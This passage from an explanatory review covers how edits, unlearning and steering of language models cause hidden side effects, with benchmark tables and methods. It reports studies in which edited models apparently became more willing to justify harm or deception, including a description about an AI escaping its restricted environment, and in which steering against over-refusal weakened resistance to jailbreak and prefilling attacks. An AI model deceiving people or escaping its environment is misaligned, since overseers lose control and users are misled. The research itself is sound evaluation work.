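A user would notice a loss of 12 to 14 points, but this test was designed to be as hard as possible. Each question came with all three of its competing documents, two of which were wrong. In most real searches, more of the documents would agree, so the loss would probably be smaller. The result matters most for products that read web pages or other sources an attacker could alter.

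Across five versions of the model, those with a larger rise in AURC had lower accuracy in this test. The size of M was a much less reliable predictor of which questions a model would get wrong. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, M scored 0.70 after gentle LoRA, compared with 0.52 for the original model's confidence. After MEMIT, M scored 0.51, compared with 0.60 for the original's confidence. A developer can use the AURC test to reject a damaged model but not to choose which of its answers to block.

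The test takes little compute to run on other edits because it needs only the probabilities of two answers. Its results may differ a lot for safety edits, which rarely involve a thousand separate changes.

### Collapses that edit success missed

Three of the five combinations of model and method that Anand ran with standard settings fell to about the level of guessing on MMLU after 1,000 edits:

| Method and model | MMLU |
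|---|---|
| AlphaEdit on Qwen | 27.50% |
| MEMIT on Mistral | 24.25% |
| Aggressive LoRA on Mistral | 21.25% |

Edit success, the share of edits that produced the new answer, stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal. AlphaEdit's 2.9% on written answers shows that the Qwen model had broken down, whereas a low MMLU score alone can come from a model that always picks the same letter. Perplexity often exposes a collapse, but it would have been hard to interpret here because it was similar for the collapsed AlphaEdit model (30.7) and the gentle LoRA model (29.0), whose MMLU score was intact.

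These methods may not always collapse after this many edits. To save compute, Anand estimated the statistics that MEMIT and AlphaEdit rely on from 20,000 samples instead of the usual 100,000, which may have made both methods less stable. The order of the edits also affected the results. When the same edits were applied in two other orders, Qwen edited with AlphaEdit scored 24.5% and 51.75% on MMLU. Batch size made a large difference too, with a score of 57.5% when AlphaEdit made 200 edits at a time and 22.75% when it made 50. A developer therefore has to test the finished model, because a good result with the same method and edits in one order doesn't guarantee a good result in another.

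## Knowledge close to the removed material

Anand's test facts shared no subject with the edited ones. Knowledge that shares a subject with the target is usually damaged more, because the model uses many of the same weights and activations for both. A model that has unlearned how to make a virus more dangerous may also get worse at explaining how vaccines work.

### Why damage concentrates near the target

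A very simple model shows the cause. Suppose its output for an input x is w · x, where w is its list of weights. A training step that changes the output on a forget example f adds a multiple of f to the weights:

w′ = w + c · f

The output on any other input x changes by c · (f · x). If all inputs have length one, the output on a harmless example with a similarity f · x of 0.8 changes 80% as much as the target's, while at a similarity of 0.05 it changes 5% as much. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) proves results of this kind for linear and logistic regression. Language models are far more complicated, but *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found the same pattern in its unlearning experiments. The closer a retain example was to the forget set in the model's internal representations, the more the model's answer changed.

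A broad benchmark contains little of this nearby knowledge. If an edit costs 30 points on two of MMLU's 57 subjects and nothing elsewhere, the average over equally weighted subjects falls by 2 × 30 / 57, or about 1.1 points. Something very similar happened when the creators of WMDP used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge from Zephyr-7B. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, a critique of unlearning benchmarks, reprint the scores:

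| MMLU subject | Original | After RMU |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% |
| All subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% |

The virology score has fallen to about the level of guessing. If all subjects were weighted equally, these four would account for 0.9 points of the 1-point drop in the average.

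Checking MMLU scores by subject helps, but each subject has only about 250 questions, so each score has a margin of error of about six points. That margin could hide a modest loss, though not a collapse. Evaluators who care about nearby knowledge need a test designed to measure it.

### How the tests choose their neighbours

The usual test in model editing is locality. With CounterFact, the set of false facts used in several earlier experiments, evaluators ask about other subjects that share the edited fact's original answer. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* gives the example of an edit that changes Watts Humphrey's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to MIT. If Mike also works at the Illinois Institute, the evaluator asks where Mike works, and the model passes if it still assigns the Illinois Institute a higher probability than MIT.

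This choice of neighbour makes sense because a clumsy edit might make the model say that everyone at Illinois is at MIT. But like letter scoring, the comparison ignores all other answers, so the model passes even if the probability of Illinois drops from 0.6 to 0.02, as long as the probability of MIT stays below that of Illinois.

ZsRE, another common dataset, uses questions unrelated to the edit, such as who played a character's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*. Before any edit, only about 33% of Llama-3-8B's answers to 2,000 of these questions agreed with the dataset. A common scoring method feeds the model the reference answer token by token and counts how many tokens it predicts correctly. The unedited model scored 40.6% on questions it could answer and 37.6% on those it couldn't, partly because "Institute of Technology" is easy to predict after "Massachusetts". Because these scores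 are so close, the method is a poor way to detect lost knowledge.

Neither dataset's locality questions focus on other facts about the edited subject. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) builds a test from such facts. After an edit that changes the US president, the model's answers about the country's capital and currency must stay the same. Its answer about who the president's spouse is should change, so a test that counted this change as damage would penalise a correct edit.

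Some researchers have instead used MMLU questions to test locality. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) found that most editing methods scored about as well as the unedited model on these questions, but that the methods differed clearly from one another on purpose-built questions.

In unlearning, the corresponding measure is accuracy on retain-set questions. Benchmark designers choose these in very different ways:

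- WMDP uses the four MMLU subjects in the table above. They are close to the target, but exam questions cover only part of what a doctor or a network administrator might ask.
- TOFU has 200 invented authors, and the model must forget some and remember the rest. The retain questions look like the forget questions but concern different people.
- MUSE, by Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MUSE*, has one test that removes the Harry Potter novels and keeps a fan wiki about them. Another divides news articles at random, so most retained articles have no particular connection to the removed ones.

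Neighbours can also be close in wording. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) studied questions with a fixed pattern, such as "What is the full name of the author born in …?", and found that unlearning suppressed the pattern of the answer more than the name in it. The model might therefore answer a harmless question with the same wording less well, even if its subject is far from the removed topic. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) tests both kinds of neighbour, with some retain questions at graded distances from the topic and others in similar wording. It keeps some of the more distant topics out of training to check whether protection extends to them.

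Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, use the forget set to generate test questions close to the removed material. A language model picks keywords from each harmful passage and writes harmless questions around them, so a passage about mixing chemicals for a bomb might lead to a question about mixing ingredients for a cake. They report that a judge rated the unlearned model's answers 1 out of 10 in 75.2% of these test cases, typically because the answers were incomplete or gibberish, although the original model could answer the questions. This method misses related topics that use different vocabulary.

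### When one prompt contains both

Most of these tests put removed and retained material in separate prompts. Thaker and colleagues first showed how much loss such tests can miss. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% evaluated their methods with separate forget and retain questions. A method can do well on these tests by recognising a prompt's topic and treating the whole prompt as allowed or forbidden.

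The first test used TOFU and put two questions in each prompt, one about an author the model should have forgotten and one about an author it should still know. A model retrained without data on the first author made up an answer about that author and answered the second question correctly. A model trained to decline forget-set questions replied only "I'm not sure I can help with that." ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden prompts, answered both questions in one example but more often refused both. Gradient ascent, an older method, did about as well on paired questions as on single ones, though its answers to single questions were already worse.

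For the other, even smaller change, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in ordinary MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", after removing questions it might have answered correctly. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the altered questions. After RMU, accuracy across MMLU fell by about 28 points, to little better than guessing. RMU-LAT, a version with added adversarial training, did worse than guessing in every category they plotted.

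Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), a team that includes several of the same researchers, turned both changes into a benchmark called BLUR. They wrote paired questions for four unlearning benchmarks, including one about celebrities. Their retain score is the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the unlearned model's reply. The table compares the score when the retain question stands alone with the score when it follows a forget question:

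| Method | Harry Potter, alone | Paired | WMDP, alone | Paired | Celebrities, alone | Paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| NPO + KL | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| SCRUB | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

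Every score falls by at least half. Adding a KL penalty on the retain set made little difference to the paired scores.

The table probably overstates the effect of unlearning, because it has no paired score for the original model. In one example, the original model worded its explanation of Euler's theorem quite differently when another question came first, so it would have scored lower too. Some of the unlearned models were also badly damaged even without pairing. On WMDP's retain questions alone, answers from the gradient ascent and NPO models had perplexities of 69 to 447, compared with 1.4 for the original model's answers.

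BLUR's version of the option swap gives a cleaner comparison. RMU's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7% when a keyword from the forget set replaced a wrong option. Accuracy changed by less than two points, mostly upwards, for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB, with or without KL. Hu and colleagues suggest that these methods make forget-set terms less probable, so a wrong option containing one is easier to reject. RMU's accuracy fell less here than in the earlier test, perhaps because BLUR picks from a list of keywords, while the earlier test used "SARS-CoV-2", which is especially common in the forget set.

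Newer work includes the missing control. Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, tested original and unlearned models on ordinary MMLU questions, on questions with some forget-related content inserted, and on questions that followed one from WMDP. They scored only the answer to the harmless question and averaged over ten runs:

| Model | MMLU | With inserted content | After a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
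| Zephyr-7B, original | 58.1% | 61.1% | 55.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 56.5% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU-LAT | 57.5% | 46.7% | 24.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, RA² | 56.6% | 56.9% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 72.9% | 71.9% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, RMU | 57.3% | 54.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, RA² | 66.6% | 66.0% | 50.6% |

When a WMDP question came first, the original Zephyr's score fell by about 2 points and the RMU version's fell by 27. Of the three unlearned Zephyr models, RMU-LAT scored highest on ordinary MMLU and lowest on both altered versions.

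RMU shifts activations on forget-set text towards a random vector, and the later layers may be unable to use the result. A harmless prompt that mentions biosecurity can apparently cause the same shift. The RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but after a preface about a biosafety topic, it wrote "This is a saaaa".

RA², the researchers' own method, moves those activations towards ones that ordinary text produces. Reversing the direction of this shift hardly changed accuracy on hazardous biology (29.3% before, 29.5% after) or MMLU (56.6% before, 57.1% after), but accuracy when a WMDP question came first fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. On the two standard scores alone, these models would have looked equally good. RA² does not eliminate the problem, since Zephyr still lost about 14 points with it when a WMDP question came first.

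### How damage falls with distance

A single retain score can't show how far damage spreads. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, grouped Wikipedia passages into ten topics and made 100 forget sets of 50 passages each. They unlearned each set separately, then measured perplexity on the forget set, on other passages about the same topic and on the other nine topics. For Llama-3.1-8B with gradient ascent, they also tested accuracy on multiple-choice questions written from the passages:

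| Passages | Perplexity multiplied by | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 4.97 | 61.4% | 52.1% |
| Same topic | 3.49 | 57.9% | 54.3% |
| Other topics | 2.31 | 59.0% | 56.2% |

Damage falls with distance from the removed material on both measures, but accuracy dropped less than a point more on the same topic than on other topics. The edit was also inefficient, lowering accuracy by about 3 points on unrelated topics and only 9 on its target. Gradient ascent has no retain term here, so other methods may do better. The study's two other methods, NPO and UNDIAL, raised average perplexity on the forget set to at most 1.65 times its original value.

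Su and colleagues could partly predict how damage would spread before unlearning, mainly by comparing the text of the forget set with the text they planned to test. For the gradient ascent runs on Llama, their best predictors explained about 82% of the variation in relative damage when they left out one topic at a time, and 71% on a final unseen topic. A developer could use these predictions to choose which neighbours to test.

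In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) measured in more detail how unlearning hazardous biology affects related topics. They extracted 584 topics from WMDP, found the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles for each, and used a language model to write five multiple-choice questions per article. They tested eight unlearning methods on Llama3-8B-Instruct. All eight reduced accuracy most near the target topics, and for most methods accuracy recovered with distance. The recovery was smooth for ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that lacks knowledge of the topic. With TAR and gradient difference, accuracy stayed well below the original model's even on remote topics.

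ELM's curve was almost the same on four base models, and RMU's was almost the same on two, so the researchers conclude that the curve's shape depends mainly on the method. That is plausible, but they didn't repeat the comparison for the other six methods.

Their distances between topics are rough. The neighbours of Agent Orange, the herbicide, include a punk album and the blood orange. Human raters could tell a very close topic from a distant one 85–97% of the time but did no better than chance when both were distant. The answer key is also unbalanced, with C correct for 44.1% of questions and A for 10.2%. Rinberg and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect comparisons because all the models get the same questions. But it would if unlearning made a model favour one letter.

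The unlearned models did much better on the nearest Wikipedia questions than on WMDP itself. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that the methods suppress answers to particular questions and leave the underlying concept mostly intact. But the answer to a question based on an encyclopedia article about anthrax may be a harmless fact, which a precise edit should preserve.

### Which losses count as damage

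Hu and colleagues give the hard case of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox is botulinum toxin, which could also be used as a weapon. Much of the knowledge close to the hazardous material being removed is dual-use in this way, and researchers disagree about whether a model should keep it.

WMDP puts virology in the retain set, so RMU's 26.5-point drop in virology counts as damage. When Doshi and Stickland tried to remove biology in general, they left ten MMLU subjects, including virology, nutrition and professional medicine, out of the retain score and used them to measure unlearning, so the same drop would count as success. *GONE* (2026) also tests knowledge close to the target to see whether unlearning removed a concept or only taught the model to refuse. Some loss of nearby knowledge may be desirable, because a model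 might be able to reconstruct dangerous knowledge from harmless pieces.

A written rule at least shows readers which losses count as damage. Ko and colleagues don't count a loss as damage if a passage in the forget set supports the answer. If the forget set defines COVID-19, the model may lose that definition without penalty. Ling and colleagues instead protect any answer that neither conveys the removed knowledge nor helps someone infer or retrieve it. This rule is closer to what a developer wants from a safety edit, but someone has to judge the borderline questions.

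Retraining a model without the removed material can show which losses were avoidable. On the Harry Potter test in MUSE, the retain score measures knowledge of a Harry Potter wiki. Ling and colleagues list a retain score of 69.1 for a model retrained without the novels, compared with 66.9 for the original. Five unlearning methods reduced knowledge of the novels below the retrained model's level, but their retain scores were 37 to 57. Forgetting the novels didn't require losing so much knowledge of the wiki. However, retraining can't settle whether a developer should want to keep dual-use knowledge.

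Rinberg and colleagues don't define a good curve, because that depends on the application. A developer therefore has to decide before the edit which nearby topics the model must lose, which it must keep and which it may lose. The developer then has to report accuracy on each group, because a single score for the whole field can't show which topics the model has lost. In virology, the model would have to lose ways to make a virus spread more easily and keep vaccine schedules, while details of influenza's surface proteins might be optional.

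## Behaviour changes that no fixed test covers

Every test described so far requires someone to name what might break, so a developer who worries about virology tests virology. But an edit can also change a model in ways nobody would think to test. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026), Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues made ten small factual edits to a Llama model, which then started describing entertainers as political exiles and prisoners, often with ties to Albania or the Soviet Union. No standard benchmark tests for that change. They found it by having one language model look for differences and another check them.

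### From paired answers to tested descriptions

Their method has five steps:

1. They sort a large collection of prompts into groups on related subjects.
2. The original and edited models answer the same prompts with the same sampling settings.
3. For each group, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and writes a short description of how the two sets differ.
4. A cheaper model, the judge, gets that description and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 didn't see. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the description of the original model.
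5. The researchers repeat step 4 between 80 and 400 times for each description and test whether the ratings separate the two models.

The discrimination score, or AUC, is the chance that a random answer from the original model gets a higher rating than a random answer from the edited one. A useless description scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. At 0.6, a judge comparing one answer from each model would rank them correctly 60% of the time.

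With 135 descriptions and a 5% threshold, an edit that changed nothing would still give about seven false alarms. The researchers therefore use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that meets

p(i) ≤ 0.05 · i / M

where i is its position in the order and M is the number of descriptions. That description and all those before it pass. If only one of 135 passes, its p-value has to be below 0.0004, but if 41 pass, the weakest needs only 0.015. The correction is meant to keep false findings to about 5% of those reported, or roughly two in 41.

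### Planted changes

Pope and colleagues tested the method on changes they had made themselves. They told a Gemini model to answer as someone with a particular trait, such as an interest in mathematics or a belief in Hinduism, and compared it with the same model without the instruction. They tried 36 traits, four times each, and looked for each trait using only prompts about the other 35.

In every run, at least one description that passed the test named the planted trait. On average, 65% of the prompt groups produced such a description. The descriptions had an average discrimination score of 0.94 on the group they came from and 0.88 on other groups. A third model judged whether a description matched the trait, and it agreed with two human raters about as often as the raters agreed with each other.

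Some traits were much harder to find than others. A wish to influence the world turned up in 88% of the groups, but opposition to LGBTQ rights turned up in only 10%, probably because the model tended not to express it even when told to.

This was an easy test, because an instruction to play a character affects almost every answer. If a safety edit changed one answer in 200, only about 10% of the 20-answer groups given to GPT-5 would contain any changed answers, and GPT-5 could hardly detect a pattern from so few.

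### Ten factual edits and one unlearned book series

Pope and colleagues then tried two real edits. In the first, they used ROME to change ten facts in Llama-3-8B, one after another. The second was a published version of Llama-2-7B that had unlearned the Harry Potter books. They used three collections of prompts and ran the whole procedure three times. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed, with their average discrimination score in brackets:

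| Prompts | Groups | After ten factual edits | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements of opinion or personality | 135 | 41 (0.63) | 0 |
| Openings of Wikipedia sentences | 50 | 37 (0.71) | 10 (0.59) |
| Questions that invite common misconceptions | 15 | 13 (0.71) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The ten edits changed far more than the facts they targeted. Besides the drift towards Eastern European politics, the edited model tended to answer personal questions as if writing a psychological assessment, with diagnoses and rating scales. The researchers suspect that the political theme came from the edits, since one gave Tirana, the capital of Albania, as the place where a man died, and another used Tajikistan. A fixed test that compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" on the same opinion statements showed an average shift of only 0.015. The edited model agreed with about the same statements as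 before but wrote about them differently.

When asked to complete sentences about actors, religions and careers, the unlearned model left blanks or filled them with vague or wrong details. None of the ten or so descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, so the damage had spread to facts unrelated to the books. The damage was mild, with no description scoring above 0.644. The researchers found no change in opinions. This is fairly good evidence that the unlearning did not affect them, because the test used 400 ratings per description for this model, which made it more sensitive than the test of the factual edits, which used 200.

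The most alarming finding about the factual edits has the weakest support. According to the researchers' summary, the edited model was more willing to justify harm or deception. One description behind this summary concerns whether an AI should try to escape its restricted environment. That description scored 0.584 on its own group of prompts and 0.492, no better than chance, on the others.

A description can also pass even if part of it is wrong. Suppose GPT-5 writes that the edited model mentions Albania more often and is more willing to deceive. If only the claim about Albania is true, the judge can still use it to tell the models apart. Pope and colleagues say that a passing description is a sign that the models differ, but that some of its clauses may be inaccurate. They didn't test the themes in their summaries separately. A developer who reads that an edit made a model more deceptive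 should test that claim on its own, with new prompts about deception.

### How much depends on the judge and the prompts

The choice of judge made a large difference to the counts. Pope and colleagues repeated the work with two other models in that role. Of the 200 descriptions for each edit, the numbers that passed were:

| Judge | Ten factual edits | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next (the main judge) | 88 | 10 |
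| GPT-5-nano | 50 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42 | 1 |

All three judges found more change after the factual edits than after unlearning. The two judges with lower counts probably missed real differences that Qwen3-Next found. Qwen3-Next wasn't told which model had written each answer, and it could hardly have separated them so often by luck. A developer who had used Gemini as the judge would have found almost nothing wrong with the unlearned model, so a short list of findings is poor evidence that an edit had no side effects.

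The prompts matter at least as much, because without the Wikipedia openings the unlearned model would have looked almost untouched. The method examines typical answers, so it can miss rare failures and those that only adversarial prompts trigger. The researchers also used single-turn conversations and cut answers off at 112 tokens, so they would miss looping that starts after a page.

Checking all 200 descriptions costs less than $25 in fees for the outside models, at about nine cents each. The developer also has to generate between 16,000 and 82,000 answers for each edit and prompt collection. The method is affordable for a final check on an edit but too slow for continuous monitoring.

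### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Another approach is to measure every behaviour on a long fixed list, as Ong and colleagues did with 67 behaviours. They steered each behaviour at five strengths and generated four answers to each of 96 prompts at each strength, which came to about 128,000 answers per model. Scoring every answer for all 67 behaviours produced 8.6 million scores per model.

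A typical steered behaviour had 22 to 33 side effects, but many of these were the same effect measured several times. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. It ranges from brief answers to answers in which the model explains more, offers more help and takes more initiative. A report of 30 side effects may therefore reflect little more than a shift to a fuller or briefer style, although roughly half of the significant effects remained after the researchers removed this pattern.

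Developers often look for side effects by comparing steering vectors, which takes less work than testing the model's behaviour. If the vector for a new behaviour points in a very different direction from the one for refusal, they assume it won't affect refusal. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. Ong and colleagues found that such measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the effect on refusal, so a low value is no evidence that a vector is safe.

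Side effects can differ depending on which of two behaviours the developer steers. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, 18–26% had opposite effects like this. The cosine similarity between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects correctly.

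The researchers' own forecast is

predicted effect = ⟨W · vᵢ, rⱼ⟩

Here vᵢ is the steering vector for behaviour i. W is a matrix that estimates how later layers will transform a change to the activations, and rⱼ is a probe that detects behaviour j in those later layers. W and the probes are fitted on ordinary answers from the unsteered model.

For example, suppose the activations have only two dimensions, the steering vector is (1, 0) and the probe is (0, 1). The two are at right angles, so comparing them directly predicts no effect. But if the layers in between turn (1, 0) into (0.6, −0.8), the forecast is −0.8, meaning that steering will suppress the behaviour. Swapping which behaviour is steered and which is probed changes both the vector and the probe, so the forecast can have a different sign.

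For behaviours new to the forecast, its ranking of side effects had an average correlation of 0.35 to 0.39 with the measured ranking, depending on the model, versus 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. For the tenth of side effects it predicted would be largest, the forecast got the direction right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It required fewer than 2,100 answers per model.

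That is a real improvement, but between a fifth and a third of those directions were still wrong. The forecast was also worse at finding the largest side effects than a simple list of the behaviours that steering usually shifts most. These results exclude the 21 to 30 of the 67 behaviours that the probes couldn't detect reliably. A developer could use the forecast to decide what to measure first, but a forecast of no change isn't a reason to skip the measurement.

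The scores used to measure these effects may be consistent without matching what users would notice. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first (correlation 0.93), but blind human ratings reproduced the judge's ordering on only four of the 15 behaviours that people checked.

### Resistance to misuse can get worse unnoticed

An edit has to preserve a model's existing safeguards, among other things. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) tested this with an edit that many developers would want. They used five steering methods to make four chat models, with up to eight billion parameters each, refuse fewer harmless requests that sound dangerous.

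They then checked three things that should have stayed the same. The models mostly kept their fluency, their benchmark scores and their refusals of plainly harmful requests. Safety scores on those requests fell by at most 10 points out of 100 and sometimes rose. But on adversarial prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards, the safety score fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

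The steering examples had included harmful requests paired with refusals to protect this behaviour. This worked for requests that resembled the examples. Goyal and Daumé found that the model represents harmful requests in adversarial form more like harmless ones, so a vector that makes the model more likely to answer harmless requests also affects the adversarial ones. Adding known adversarial prompts to the examples might help, but the researchers warn that the protection may not extend to new ones.

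They got a similar result with a different target. Steering made models rely more on a supplied document when it contradicted their memory, and the models could still answer from memory when there was no document. But irrelevant or misleading text caused them to make mistakes more often. Anand's edited models, described earlier, also became worse at distinguishing reliable documents from unreliable ones. In both cases, standard capability tests showed little sign of the problem.

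The largest models in this experiment are small by current standards, so the drop may be larger or smaller in a frontier model. Either way, an evaluator has to run the same adversarial safety tests on the original and edited models, even when the edit was meant to make the model more useful and had nothing to do with misuse.

### When a change counts as harm

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, looked at a wider range of safety behaviour. They steered three models with two to eight billion parameters to change one of three things: compliance with harmful requests, hallucination or bias. They then tested the models on 17 datasets, which also covered flattery, moral judgement, political views and reasoning. Their score for side effects is

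√( (1/n) · Σ (steered score − original score)² )

summed over the n datasets that weren't the target. Reasoning changed by less than 2% on this measure. Social behaviour, such as flattering users or trying to prolong a conversation, and judgements about morals and politics changed most. If a developer had tested only reasoning, the steering would have looked nearly harmless.

The formula squares each change, so it penalises improvements as well as harms, and an edit that made a model less sycophantic would get a worse score for it.

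Some behaviours have no agreed direction of improvement. When Siu and colleagues steered models to contradict the supplied text less often, Gemma-2-2B moved to the left politically and Llama-3.1-8B moved to the right. Many people would object to either shift, if only because nobody chose it. But the developer has to decide whether a shift of two points matters, because a statistical test can't settle that. The developer also has to judge the changes that Pope and colleagues' test finds, since with enough ratings it will flag a harmless change in tone as easily as a new willingness to deceive.

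Siu and colleagues reduced the side effects in two ways. First, they discarded steering settings that moved the model too far from the original on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. Without this check, the side-effect score often more than doubled. Second, they used conditional steering, which applies the vector only when a prompt resembles those it is meant for. This usually gave a better balance between the target effect and side effects, but it didn't eliminate the side effects. In one case, conditional steering against hallucination made Llama-3.1-8B more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests. Conditional steering also worked badly when bias was the target, probably because prompts about bias are too similar to ordinary ones for the condition to separate them.

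### Bias scores that improve for the wrong reason

Reducing one kind of bias can make another worse. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four methods, including two forms of steering and a weight edit, to ten models. Each time, they targeted one type of bias (race, religion, gender or profession) and measured all four. The targeted bias sometimes fell, but often other biases rose or the model became less coherent. Results for single categories can be imprecise. For example, the test has only 78 questions about religion, so the religion score has a margin of error of about 11 points.

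In StereoSet, a model reads a sentence and assigns probabilities to three continuations: one that fits a stereotype, one that contradicts it and one that is irrelevant. After a sentence about a neighbour's ethnicity, for example, the irrelevant option is "Dogs have funny tails." The stereotype score is the percentage of questions on which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than its opposite, and 50 is ideal. The score doesn't count the irrelevant option, so a model that gives the remark about dogs the highest probability after the edit can still score 50.

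A separate coherence score gives the percentage of questions on which at least one of the relevant continuations beats the irrelevant one. StereoSet also combines the two:

combined score = coherence · min(stereotype, 100 − stereotype) / 50

The combined score can rise for very different reasons, as these invented results show:

| Model | Coherence | Stereotype score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
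| Original | 85 | 65 | 59.5 |
| Edit A | 97 | 65 | 67.9 |
| Edit B | 70 | 50 | 70.0 |

Edit A did not change the preference for stereotypes and only made irrelevant continuations less likely. Edit B removed the preference but increased how often the model chose an irrelevant continuation, from 15% of questions to 30%. Someone who saw only the last column would think that both edits had reduced bias and that B was slightly better.

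Raedler, Li and colleagues, in *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, found something like Edit A in real models. When they steered pretrained models away from social bias, stereotyped outputs became less common, as intended. In fine-tuned models, the same kind of steering mainly suppressed unrelated outputs, and the aggregate scores hid the difference. This matters because developers usually apply safety edits to fine-tuned models. They suspect that fine-tuning packs the model's internal representations into fewer directions, so that a steering vector affects several behaviours at once. Reporting how often the model prefers each of the three continuations, before and after the edit, would show whether stereotypes had become less likely or something else had changed.

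## Edit strength, combined scores and gaming

A bias score, like every other measure of an edited model, depends on the strength of the edit. Stronger edits usually produce more of the target effect and do more damage. A result at one strength, chosen by the tester, is therefore a single point on a curve.

### One point on a curve

Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, steered Llama-2-7b-chat away from harmful answers at three strengths. They attacked it with jailbreak prompts and also by prefilling, in which the attacker supplies the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer and the model continues from there. GPT-4 graded its ordinary conversations on MT-Bench. They tested two alternatives to steering in the same way:

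| Llama-2-7b-chat | Jailbreaks that worked | Prefilling attacks that worked | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Steering, strength 0.25 | 19.5% | 88% | 6.24 |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Steering, strength 0.75 | 17.6% | 74% | 4.67 |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of good and bad answers | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
| Cautious system prompt | 11.6% | 90% | 3.54 |

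Someone could report only that steering at strength 0.5 lowers the MT-Bench score by half a point, or only that steering at 0.75 stops a fifth of the prefilling attacks that used to work. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the score by another 1.38 points, nearly three times the drop from zero to 0.5. The researchers say that losing one point is, in some cases, roughly equivalent to halving the computing used for pretraining. The benefits at low strength are also uncertain, because the test used only 50 prefilling requests and the drop in attack success from 92% to 86% is a difference of three requests.

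Fine-tuning did better than steering at 0.25 or 0.5 on all three measures, so it dominates those two settings. At 0.75, steering resisted prefilling slightly better than fine-tuning but did far more damage, so the choice depends on what the developer needs. The settings that no other setting dominates form the Pareto frontier. To compare two methods fairly, an evaluator has to compare their frontiers, or at least the damage each does at the same target effect. Sprejer and colleagues, who tested their steering tool at one strength, call for full curves of this kind in future work.

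Increasing the strength of an edit can also weaken its intended effect. In *PIVOT* (2026), a study of steering AI tutors towards particular teaching moves, the share of replies with the intended move rose with strength, peaked at moderate values and then fell. Relevance and fluency held up at first and then dropped sharply. Past the peak, extra strength reduces both the intended effect and the quality of the replies, so a method tested only at those strengths would look much worse than it is.

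### Twenty-three methods on the same curves

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, drew such curves for 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning. Their test suite, SteerScope, came out in October 2026 and has 15 metrics. One measures the target effect, which is how clearly a reply expresses a chosen concept on a scale from 0 to 2. Eleven measure side effects:

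- relevance and fluency, which a judge model grades
- MMLU, easy mathematics problems, IFEval and a set of language-understanding tasks
- truthfulness, and two scores for social bias
- the share of jailbreaks that work and the share of harmless requests that the model refuses

The remaining three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

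Strength settings are not comparable across methods. In SteerScope, they run from 0.04 to 1 for one method and from 1 to 200 for another. SteerScope therefore plots damage against target effect instead of strength. It calculates damage by dividing the loss on each of eleven side-effect metrics by that metric's range, then averaging the results. A value of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points.

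Activation steering produced a stronger target effect than prompting only when it also did more damage. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction about the concept, and the software put it before the user's request. A-PSR, a steering method that learns a direction and adjusts its strength from token to token, had a stronger effect than prompting. It raised concept expression by 1.30 points on the larger model, with average damage of 0.12. A developer who needs that much effect might accept the damage.

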